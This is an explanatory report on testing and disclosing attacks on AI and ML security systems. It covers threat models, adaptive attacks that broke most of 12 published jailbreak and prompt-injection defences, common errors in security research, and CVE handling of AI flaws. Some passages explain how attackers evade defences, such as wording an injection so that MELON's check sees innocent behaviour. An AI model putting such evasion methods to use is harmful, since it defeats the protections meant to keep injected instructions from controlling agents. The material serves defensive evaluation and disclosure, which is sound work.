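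Padding can also work without targeting a particular model. In *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense*, Juarez, Imani and colleagues (2015) used dummy packets to fill gaps in the traffic that could reveal which site a user was visiting. This reduced the best attack's accuracy from 91% to 20%, with no added delay and less than 60% extra bandwidth. When users could also visit sites outside the eavesdropper's list, only 1% of the attack's identifications were correct, partly because visits to the listed sites were rare.

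A stronger approach makes the traffic of different sites look alike. If seven equally popular sites produce identical traffic after padding, no model can identify the right one more than one time in seven on average, however much it is retrained. *Lightening the Load* (2025) groups similar sites to reduce the overhead of a defence that provably limits an eavesdropper's accuracy in this way. In 33 configurations, an eavesdropper who knew about the defence never exceeded the calculated limit. With added delay capped at 20%, the grouping reduced the bandwidth overhead for Tor's hidden sites by 8 percentage points compared with the original defence.

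## Testing defences and checking them against real attacks

A defence against website fingerprinting can look strong until the eavesdropper retrains their classifier on the altered traffic. Most defences against attacks on AI could fail in the same way. If no attack succeeded in a test, the defence may be strong, or the testers may not have adapted their attacks to its design. To find out which, they have to state what kind of attacker the defence should stop, and then try as hard as that attacker would to break it.

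### Writing a threat model

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a threat model by the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, and recommends that researchers add the costs to attacker and defender. Each part should cover the whole system. For example, an attacker who knows every parameter of a model, but not how the software prepares a file for it, has only partial knowledge of the system.

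They also advise against the terms "white-box" and "black-box" because researchers use them inconsistently. A white-box attacker has the training data in some papers but not in others. It is clearer to list which parts of the system the attacker can read or change, and whether the system returns a score, a verdict or nothing.

Here is an invented threat model for a Windows malware detector that a vendor sells to companies:

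| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | A signature check, a model with a 0.1% false positive rate, and a sandbox for files about which the model is uncertain |
| Goal | To run a password-stealing program on a customer's computer for a day without an alarm |
| Knowledge | Which measurements the model takes, but not its parameters or training data |
| Access | A purchased copy of the product that gives verdicts, but no scores, on any number of files |
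| Permitted changes | Any edit that leaves the program able to run and steal passwords |
| Strategy | Train an imitation on the product's verdicts, alter the program to evade the imitation, and check the result on the purchased copy |
| Budget | One programmer for a month, plus $10,000 |
| Outside the test | Poisoned training data and break-ins at the vendor |

These entries determine how to run the test. The testers need the complete product, because a file that evades the model but not the sandbox doesn't meet the goal. They must also run every altered file and confirm that it still steals a planted password. If the product sends unfamiliar files to the vendor, the attacker can't test in private and the "access" entry has to change.

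An attacker needs only one version of a malicious program that works, so testers should report the share of programs for which they found at least one working version within the budget, as well as the share of individual attempts that succeeded. Allahbakhsh and colleagues add that a model's error is not by itself a successful attack.

The effort an attack takes is hard to measure. Researchers often count queries, but this can mislead because an attack that uses fewer queries may take more time. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing their appearance, so that the pages evaded seven detectors. Four teams evaded all seven with every page. The winning team of two used 320 queries and finished on day 42, while a contestant working alone came third with 608 queries and finished on day 12.

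### Why testers need to know how a defence works

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak, and a key is easier to replace than a whole system. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) applies the same principle to detectors and recommends testing them with full knowledge of the model where possible.

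Cryptographers also assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine testing a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to test them all. A defence that fails after a day of work on a cluster of graphics processors only delays the attacker.

Research on image classifiers shows that a test can make a weak defence look effective if the tester ignores its design. If a defence rounds every number in the input before the model reads it, a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero, and the fast gradient sign method, which relies on the gradient, fails. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient of the model without it and make changes large enough to survive the rounding.

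In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018 they and Athalye published *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a paper on failures like the one described above. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2018 paper and a 2020 paper by Tramèr and co-authors as evidence that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break defences published at leading conferences.

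### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the retests, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

In these attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes a text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to revise the text. The researchers automated this loop with gradients, with reinforcement learning, and with a search in which an LLM rewrites earlier attempts. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the method they expected to work best.

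| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking trusted text, or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Adding an optimised prompt that discourages harmful answers | RPO | 98% |
| Training the LLM on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Screening text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
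| Screening text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checking whether the LLM still completes a secret task | Data Sentinel | 100% |
| Running the LLM a second time with a different request | MELON | 95% |

Fixed attacks from a public benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the original figure for MetaSecAlign was 2%. Such tests are misleading because the attack texts are already public and were written for other systems. A developer can train a defence to recognise those texts without making it better at recognising new ones. Some developers had used automated attacks instead, but hadn't adapted them to the defence or had given them too little computing time. One common method, GCG, sends the model 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to refine a text of only 20 tokens.

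Attacks on MELON show how knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. MELON runs the LLM once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the LLM tries to use the same tool both times, the instruction to use it probably came from the material, so MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who didn't know how MELON worked still succeeded 76% of the time. The success rate rose to 95% when an attacker who knew the design wrote an instruction telling the LLM to behave innocently if its task was to summarise.

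The separate detectors failed because many of the successful attack texts looked like routine office notes, so a detector could not have blocked them without also blocking much legitimate text. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unskilled attackers.

These figures are consistent with the competition described earlier, in which only about 3% of injections succeeded. That was the success rate for single attempts, whereas an adaptive attacker keeps revising the attack.

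The tests favoured the attackers in some ways. The attackers had ample computing power, and in the tests of the separate detectors they could see each detector's confidence score, which a real product might hide. But hiding the scores might not have helped much. On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded in every one, with only limited feedback, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The benchmarks differed from one defence to another, so the table doesn't rank the defences.

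All 12 defences try to make a model resist or recognise malicious text. None uses ordinary code to limit an agent's actions, the way FIDES and CaMeL do, so the results give no reason to abandon those designs. They do suggest that developers shouldn't rely on a defence just because a fixed set of attacks rarely succeeds against it. Even a good adaptive test can't prove that a defence is secure, since it shows only that capable people tried to break it and failed.

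Some developers now run adaptive attacks on their own models, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

### Ten errors in ordinary testing

A test can also exaggerate a detector's accuracy when nobody is attacking it. Arp and colleagues describe ten common errors in research that applies machine learning to security:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The harmless and malicious apps come from different stores |
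| Inaccurate labels | Antivirus products disagree about which files are malicious |
| Data snooping | The detector trains on files newer than those in the test |
| Spurious correlations | A network detector learns the attackers' addresses and not their behaviour |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers choose the threshold that works best on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | Researchers compare a complex model only with similar ones |
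| Inappropriate measures | Researchers report accuracy when nearly every item is harmless |
| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers treat a 1% false positive rate as low when attacks are rare |
| Laboratory-only testing | Nobody tries the detector on real, changing traffic |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore evasion and poisoning |

They looked for these errors in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias at least partly affected 90% of the papers, and data snooping 73%. The papers discussed the problem in only 22% of cases. When the researchers surveyed the papers' authors, all 49 who replied agreed that their own work might contain at least one of the errors.

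Researchers can easily make the mistake of training a detector on malware newer than the samples they test it on. If they collect two years of malware, shuffle it and set aside a tenth for testing, the training data will include later members of many families that appear in the test. A detector in use has to recognise new families without such help. Researchers can avoid the error by training on the first year and testing on the second. The two ways of splitting the data can give very different results, as they did for MalConv in EXE-Bench.

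Arp and colleagues measured how sampling bias affects DREBIN, a linear detector of Android malware. They first combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. Then they kept the harmless apps and replaced the malicious ones with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play.

| Measure | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
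| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Share of malware caught | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 96.8% | 93.0% |

The first test made DREBIN look better because the detector could partly rely on where an app came from. The web address of Google Play was one of the five features that most strongly indicated a harmless app. When all the apps came from Google Play, that clue no longer separated harmless apps from malicious ones, and the share of malware that DREBIN missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. Accuracy hardly changed, because there were ten harmless apps for every malicious one and a detector that never raised an alarm would be 90.9% accurate.

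The ratio of harmless to malicious apps also makes the results in the last row look better. The right-hand column implies a false positive rate of about 0.64%. By Bayes' theorem, if only one app in 1,000 were malicious, about 12% of DREBIN's alarms would be real, compared with 93% in the test.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a guide from August 2026, still recommends reading this list of errors before designing an experiment. Similar errors can exaggerate how well attacks work. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* examines claims that attackers can fool image classifiers over 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. It reports that such attacks work less well against real cloud services, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the original tests.

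### Do criminals use these methods?

A company also has to decide whether an attack is likely enough to justify a defence. Suppose that a successful attack would cost it $2 million, and that a defence would reduce the yearly chance of one from 5% to 1%. The defence is worth buying only if it costs less than

(0.05 − 0.01) × $2,000,000 = $80,000 a year

A laboratory test can help estimate how much the defence lowers an attack's chance of success, but not how often anyone will try the attack. If the yearly chance of a successful attack without the defence were only 0.1%, even perfect protection would be worth no more than $2,000 a year.

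Apruzzese and colleagues argue that criminals have little use for the sophisticated attacks that researchers study. In August 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which used several image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector had flagged 9,174 web pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to evade detection. The most common tricks were changing the style of the impersonated company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping images (20). Phishers have used similar tricks for decades, and none of them requires computing gradients.

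This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The analysts saw only pages about which the detector was uncertain. If a page had fooled the detector completely, it would have been confidently classified as harmless and the analysts would not have seen it. Incident reports have a similar gap, because victims can report only the attacks they notice. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how the attackers made the pages. In a 2023 presentation of the work, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

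Facebook's spam defences show why a laboratory attack may fail in practice. The first layer looks for automated activity, so it may stop an attacker who sends thousands of test queries. Later layers look for fake accounts and unusual behaviour before any model examines the content of a post. A blocked spammer usually doesn't know which layer was responsible, and may get a different response to the same post next time.

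Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only 20% included experiments on real systems. While 63% used images, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion.

The objection is especially strong for network detectors, which outsiders usually can't query. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against these detectors and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are a more realistic threat. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) makes the same case, particularly for detectors whose models keep changing.

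Many recorded attacks were also the work of researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, and notes that some involved no malice or had no clear benefit for a criminal. Researchers carried out the attacks in ATLAS that copied Proofpoint's and Kaspersky's detectors.

### What practitioners think

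Surveys show that people who build AI systems have given these attacks little priority. Most of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues questioned in 2020 did not know how to secure their models. The organisations worried most about poisoning. The 72 practitioners whom Boenisch and colleagues interviewed in 2021 put functionality ahead of security. In a 2022 study by Bieringer and colleagues, most developers lacked the knowledge to protect their systems, though about a third felt insecure about attacks. Grosse and colleagues got the general response "Why do so?" when they asked a larger group about defences that year.

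Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked in 2022 why he should prioritise adversarial examples when many attacks that were more common already evaded detection. He added that the mathematics was less of an obstacle for criminals than building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern.

These surveys measure attention, which is a poor guide to danger if people lack the knowledge to judge it. They also predate the widespread use of LLM agents. The newer *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. But it surveyed only 12 people, some recruited at a 2023 conference, so it can't show whether opinion in the industry has changed.

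### The case for testing the worst case

Researchers can defend worst-case tests even if criminals rarely compute gradients, because a gradient quickly reveals a weakness that an attacker might also find by trial and error. In a linear detector, the gradient gives every weight at once, but an attacker without it can recover the same weights with enough queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who replaces the gradient step with random changes and keeps the best result.

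Chrome's phishing detector shows the value of an early warning. Liang and colleagues published a weakness in it in 2016, and their technique still worked on the same model in 2023. Between those years, anyone who repeated the work could have evaded the detector with few resources. EchoLeak is a better example of prevention, since researchers found the flaw and Microsoft repaired it and found no sign of criminal use.

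Other evidence supports the sceptics. The AMG program evaded commercial antivirus engines less often after training against the EMBER detector than when it made random edits. A worst-case attack on a research model can therefore be a poor measure of the risk to a different product, so testers need access to the product itself.

Attackers' behaviour has also changed since 2022. In July of that year, a workshop of security specialists concluded that attacks on AI had mostly occurred in research settings, though there was some evidence of real ones. Participants expected attacks to become more common, and most to occur where there was a clear financial or strategic gain (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*). Malware authors have since written text to mislead AI tools that analyse malware, as in the Skynet and Hades samples. They used plain language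 and no gradients, which fits the sceptics' view of how criminals work. But it also weakens the argument that defending models can wait, because an attacker no longer needs mathematical skill to attempt an attack.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already argued that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than sophisticated ones and just as hard to stop. For LLMs, testing against the strongest attacks and testing against the likely ones now largely overlap, since a person rewording prompts needs few resources and is still one of the strongest attackers available. The two overlap less for malware and network detectors, and a vendor with a limited budget has reason to start with the tricks that criminals already use.

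A tester can increase the attacker's knowledge in stages. Apruzzese and colleagues praise the evaluation of FlowLens, a system that classifies network traffic, for doing this. Its designers began with attackers who didn't know that FlowLens existed, then gave them more knowledge and control. Reporting the result at each stage shows a customer how the system copes with common attacks and how much protection would remain if its design leaked.

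## Reporting and repairing vulnerabilities in AI systems

When a researcher finds a flaw in ordinary software, the routine is to report it privately to the vendor, who fixes it, and a public record then lists the versions customers should replace. This routine also works for AI products when the flaw is in the code around the model, but if it is in what the model has learned, the report can stall at almost every step.

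### From private report to patch

GitLab, a service where programmers store and discuss code, had a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks). A researcher reported it through GitLab's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. The vulnerability record appeared in February 2025. The copy held by Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, lists 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as the first safe versions.

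Its number is CVE-2024-3303. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a programme that gives each publicly known flaw one number, so that researchers, vendors and customers know they are discussing the same thing. More than 530 organisations can issue the numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). OpenAI (2025), which is one of them, sets out the usual path in its policy on assigning CVE numbers:

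1. A researcher sends a private report, which the company aims to acknowledge within three business days.
2. The security team checks that the problem is real and judges how serious it is.
3. The company often reserves a CVE number while it works on a fix. Both sides keep the details confidential.
4. Once there is a fix or a good enough mitigation, the company and the researcher agree on when to publish.
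5. The company publishes the record and credits the researcher, who may also receive a bounty.

GitLab's flaw could go through this process even though nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, because a vendor can block one route of attack through its product while the LLM itself remains just as susceptible. Microsoft did this with EchoLeak.

### Is it a flaw, and whose?

It can be hard to tell whether an AI system's failure is a vulnerability or an expected error. If a researcher reports that adding some ordinary text to a malicious file gets it past a malware detector, the vendor may reply that every detector misses some malware. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person whose sunglasses confuse a facial recognition system. The person may be wearing them to attack the system or only because they are outdoors. The CVE Program generally lets a product's owner decide what counts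 as a vulnerability, and the owner may not want to find out whether a reported failure qualifies.

OpenAI's vulnerability reporting policy excludes jailbreaks, invented facts and other model behaviour, and sends reports of these to separate channels. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for a similar boundary. It says that a model fooled by an adversarial example is still doing the calculation it was trained to do, so the fault lies with the application that exposed it to attackers. It also argues that a CVE number should help users find and fix a specific problem, which a number for a weakness shared by all models would not do. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model with a planted backdoor, because the poisoned parameters are a particular file that people can identify and replace.

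The argument works well for malicious pickle files, where changing the file format removes the danger, but less well for prompt injection. NVIDIA compares an attacked model to a database in an SQL injection, but application developers can prevent SQL injection and have no equivalent repair for an LLM. The injection competition described earlier also showed that models differ more than the argument implies. If a record identified an unusually weak version, a customer could switch to a better one.

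Even when everyone agrees that a flaw exists, it may be unclear who should fix it. Musser and colleagues point out that different organisations can own the original model, the version adapted for a product and the training algorithm. The company that receives the report may be unable to change the faulty part.

### Reproducing the attack

A vendor can usually reproduce a coding error by following the researcher's steps. An attack on an LLM may work only sometimes. If an injection succeeds on 5% of attempts, the vendor needs 59 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work once:

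1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

Confirming a repair takes longer. To be 95% confident that the success rate is now below 0.5%, the vendor would have to run the same injection 598 times without a success. Even then, the result would cover only one wording, and an attacker would try others.

The model may also have changed since the researcher tested it. Some companies continually retrain their models on new data, while others adapt a central model separately on each customer's devices. Musser and colleagues warn that an attack or defence that works on one version may fail on another. A useful report therefore needs to include the exact model version and settings, as well as the input that worked.

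### Does retraining repair the flaw?

For many learned weaknesses, a "patch" means retraining the model until the attack stops working. Musser and colleagues note that retraining can be too expensive and may introduce new weaknesses. Researchers have tried to define such a patch formally, but in some cases a model could meet the definition and still have the vulnerability.

Experiments with malware detectors by Li and colleagues and by McFadden and colleagues suggest that retraining can largely close the reported attack route while leaving others open. The customer is then not much safer, although the flaw hasn't quite moved, since the other routes were probably there all along.

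Security teams distinguish remediation, which removes a vulnerability, from mitigation, which makes an attack less likely or less harmful. A vendor that can't fix a vulnerability by retraining the model can still remediate it by withdrawing the model. Musser and colleagues expect that vendors will more often keep the model in use and add safeguards, as administrators already do with conventional flaws that are hard to patch.

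### A flaw in a whole method

The hardest case on record concerns a method and not a product. The CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of vulnerabilities, published note VU#425163 in March 2020. It covers neural networks that classify inputs and whose developers trained them by gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. According to the note, an attacker who can interact with such a network can always fool it with enough effort, which ranges from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. In symbols, for an input *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker can find an *x*′ such that

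|*x*′ − *x*| < *ε* and *f*(*x*′) = *y*′

where *f* is the trained network and *y*′ is a different label of the attacker's choice.

The note calls *ε* "arbitrary", which is too strong if it means any distance, however small. For example, the linear detector has 1,000 weights of 0.05 or −0.05 and gives the file a score of 2.5. If each input number can change by at most 0.04, the score falls by at most 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 2, so the file still scores at least 0.5 and raises an alarm. The scores of most neural networks also change continuously, so any input that isn't exactly on a boundary has some margin around it. The practical warning still holds, because that margin is often tiny and malware authors can make large changes.

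The form is designed for flaws in products and doesn't suit a flaw in nearly every neural classifier. The CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note doesn't describe any particular vendor's product. The severity score is 0, apparently because nobody filled in its components, so a customer who sorted records by severity would find the flaw at the bottom. The CERT/CC says it knows of no specific practical solution. It recommends ordinary safeguards around the model and adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. It also warns that preprocessing inputs or hiding gradients fails against an attacker who expects it.

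A buyer can learn from the note that a classifier needs other defences around it. But nobody can fully repair a method, and the CERT/CC last revised the note in June 2020. The note also leaves out decision trees and naive Bayes filters, which attackers can evade too.

### What the different records contain

| Record | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CVE record | A flaw in particular versions of a product | Prompt injection in GitLab |
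| CWE category | A type of mistake that can cause many flaws | Building prompts so that an LLM confuses instructions with data |
| CERT/CC note | A problem that may affect many vendors | VU#425163 |
| MITRE ATLAS entry | An attack technique, or a case in which someone used one | The copying of Proofpoint's email filter |
| Bug bounty report | Evidence that a researcher gives one company, often privately | The report to GitLab |

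CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a list of software and hardware weaknesses maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. The April 2026 version of MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* selects 17 of 944 weaknesses as relevant to AI. Four are specific to AI: failing to handle adversarial inputs, failing to check what a generative model produces, building prompts that allow injection, and choosing settings that make a model's output too unreliable. The other 13 are familiar mistakes, such as loading untrusted data or giving a program too many permissions. MITRE adds that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from such common mistakes, and that it's still hard to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. It has since released CWE 5.0, which adds 16 weaknesses to the list.

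The people who file records also find the categories hard to use. GCVE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* lists six CVE records in the category for adversarial inputs. One concerns Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for signing in with a face or fingerprint, and seems to belong there. Another describes an attacker who misused the AiDex chatbot to list other users' credentials, which sounds more like prompt injection. A third is a fault in how Cisco products inspect file transfers, and nothing in its description involves machine learning. Counting adversarial attacks by category would therefore give a misleading total.

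The AiDex record is also inconsistent. According to its description, the attacker must be logged in, but its severity score of 9.3 out of 10 is based on the attacker needing no privileges.

ATLAS records attacks whether or not a product had a flaw that someone could fix. In September 2022 it had 15 case studies, and Musser and colleagues thought only one of them, the poisoning of Microsoft's Tay chatbot, resembled a standard research attack carried out in the wild. They believed ATLAS severely undercounted attacks because victims avoid publicity.

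Bug bounties can fill some of that gap, but only for the kinds of flaw a company agrees to pay for. Musser and colleagues found that the early AI bounties, such as Twitter's in 2021, focused mostly on unfairness and bias. Under OpenAI's policy, payment and a CVE number are separate decisions, so a researcher may be paid for a flaw that never gets a public record.

### What the 2022 workshop wanted

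In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford held a workshop that considered whether AI needed its own system for reporting vulnerabilities. Most participants thought it did not. They knew AI flaws were awkward to handle, but believed the existing processes for numbering, scoring and disclosing vulnerabilities were broad enough if security teams and machine-learning engineers adapted them together.

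They were more worried about how little anyone knew about attacks. Most information came from researchers and security companies, few organisations kept track of their models, and many security teams lacked the skills to notice an attack. Companies that did notice one rarely told anybody. The report recommended trusted arrangements in which companies could share this information without publishing it.

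Researchers normally keep a flaw secret for a limited time so that the vendor can prepare a patch. Workshop participants disagreed about what to do when no patch is coming, and they reached no consensus. One argued that publication would then only help attackers, so more secrecy may be better. Another argued that the delay has no purpose without a patch, and that users should hear about the weakness so that they can protect themselves. Whether to publish depends largely on whether users can act on the information. A company that learns its email assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection can remove the assistant's permission to send mail, but someone whose bank uses a weak fraud detector can do very little.

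Participants agreed that people should generally know when a model is used to make high-risk decisions about them, such as those on credit or jobs. For these uses, many participants also wanted developers to disclose important trade-offs between security and performance, but not to publish every vulnerability.

### What has happened since

The CVE Program has mostly followed the advice to extend what exists. In August 2024, the CVE Board asked for a charter for an AI working group (CVE Board, 2024). By mid-2025 the group had compiled a sample of AI-related records to help the people responsible for weakness categories and severity scores (CVE Board, 2025). In October it presented a draft playbook on when flaws in AI systems should get CVE numbers. According to the board's minutes, the group believed that most problems arise in applications and not in the models themselves, a view close to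 NVIDIA's.

There is less evidence of progress on private sharing. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, supports an AI-ISAC, a centre where companies would exchange information about threats to AI, and recommends including AI vulnerabilities in the CVE Program. These proposals don't show that companies now report attacks to each other.

AI has also created a different problem for the same institutions by finding so many flaws in ordinary software. Submissions to the CVE Program rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to fully analyse every record in its National Vulnerability Database and began to concentrate on the most dangerous flaws. Records of AI flaws sometimes have a vague category or a blank score, which may now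 make them less likely to get expert attention.

The CVE Program (2026) describes a forum in July 2026 where speakers complained of duplicates, false reports and overworked volunteers, and several said that fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial that would let leading AI companies issue CVE numbers for flaws they discover in other people's software. The companies must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and, where feasible, propose a fix. These rules suit coding errors, but a weakness that appears on one attempt in twenty would be much harder to document this way.

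### Have public records led to repairs?

Some vulnerabilities in AI systems have been reported and repaired individually. Microsoft reserved a CVE number for the Windows Hello flaw on 12 February 2025 and published the record on 8 April, with corrected versions of Windows 10, Windows 11 and Windows Server. AiDex's developers fixed their chatbot in version 1.7. Customers can check whether they have these updates, which is the main purpose of a CVE record.

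It is much harder to tell how well the repairs work. The Windows Hello record doesn't include what Microsoft changed, so an outsider can't tell whether the company retrained a model, moved a threshold or added another check. Neither record includes an attack success rate from before and after the fix. To measure a repair, someone would have to run the original attack on the system before and after the repair, then let a capable attacker adapt to the repaired version.

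Publishing an attack does not guarantee that the vulnerability will be repaired. The published attack on Chrome's phishing detector kept working for years. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak within months, but that attack depended partly on conventional web flaws.

CVE records are an incomplete measure of flaws in AI systems. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, set out to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain and those about adversarial attacks. This kind of study can show what people disclose, but an increase in records could mean more flaws or only more reporting. Some repairs also leave no record. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers, where customers have nothing to install. Microsoft did publish one for the EchoLeak flaw, which it also repaired on its own servers.

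### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. The systems must resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Because the duty depends on the risks and circumstances, a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the provider broke the law. The article doesn't require a CVE record.

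These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Most malware detectors will probably fall outside Article 15, since under the Act's recitals, components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

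When Musser and colleagues surveyed the United States in 2023, it had no comparable law, only a patchwork of general rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers, which could include a vendor that exaggerates how well its model resists attack. The FTC also claims the power to punish companies that fail to take reasonable care of customers' data, but the extent of that power is disputed.

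| Measure | Legal force | Who has to do what |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers must secure high-risk systems |
| FTC rules on unfair and deceptive practices | Binding, though partly disputed | Companies must not mislead customers about security |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Binding | Nobody may break into or damage a protected computer |
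| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Organisations manage risks throughout a system's life |
| CERT/CC's advice in VU#425163 | Voluntary | Developers train and test against known attacks |

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, fits attacks on models poorly. Many of its provisions depend on unauthorised access, but a spammer who sends test messages to his own account to learn which words get past a filter is using that account as its provider intended. The Act also forbids damaging a computer without authorisation, and it defines damage broadly as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. A court might apply this provision to poisoned training data, but Musser and colleagues found it unclear how far the law covers such attacks.

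They still advised against a new law on "AI hacking". Other laws probably already prohibit malicious attacks, and a ban on deliberately misleading a model could cover people who wear sunglasses or researchers who test a product in good faith. Researchers have long worried about prosecution under the existing Act. A company can reduce that risk without new legislation by publishing a disclosure policy that authorises outsiders to test its models and states which tests it allows.
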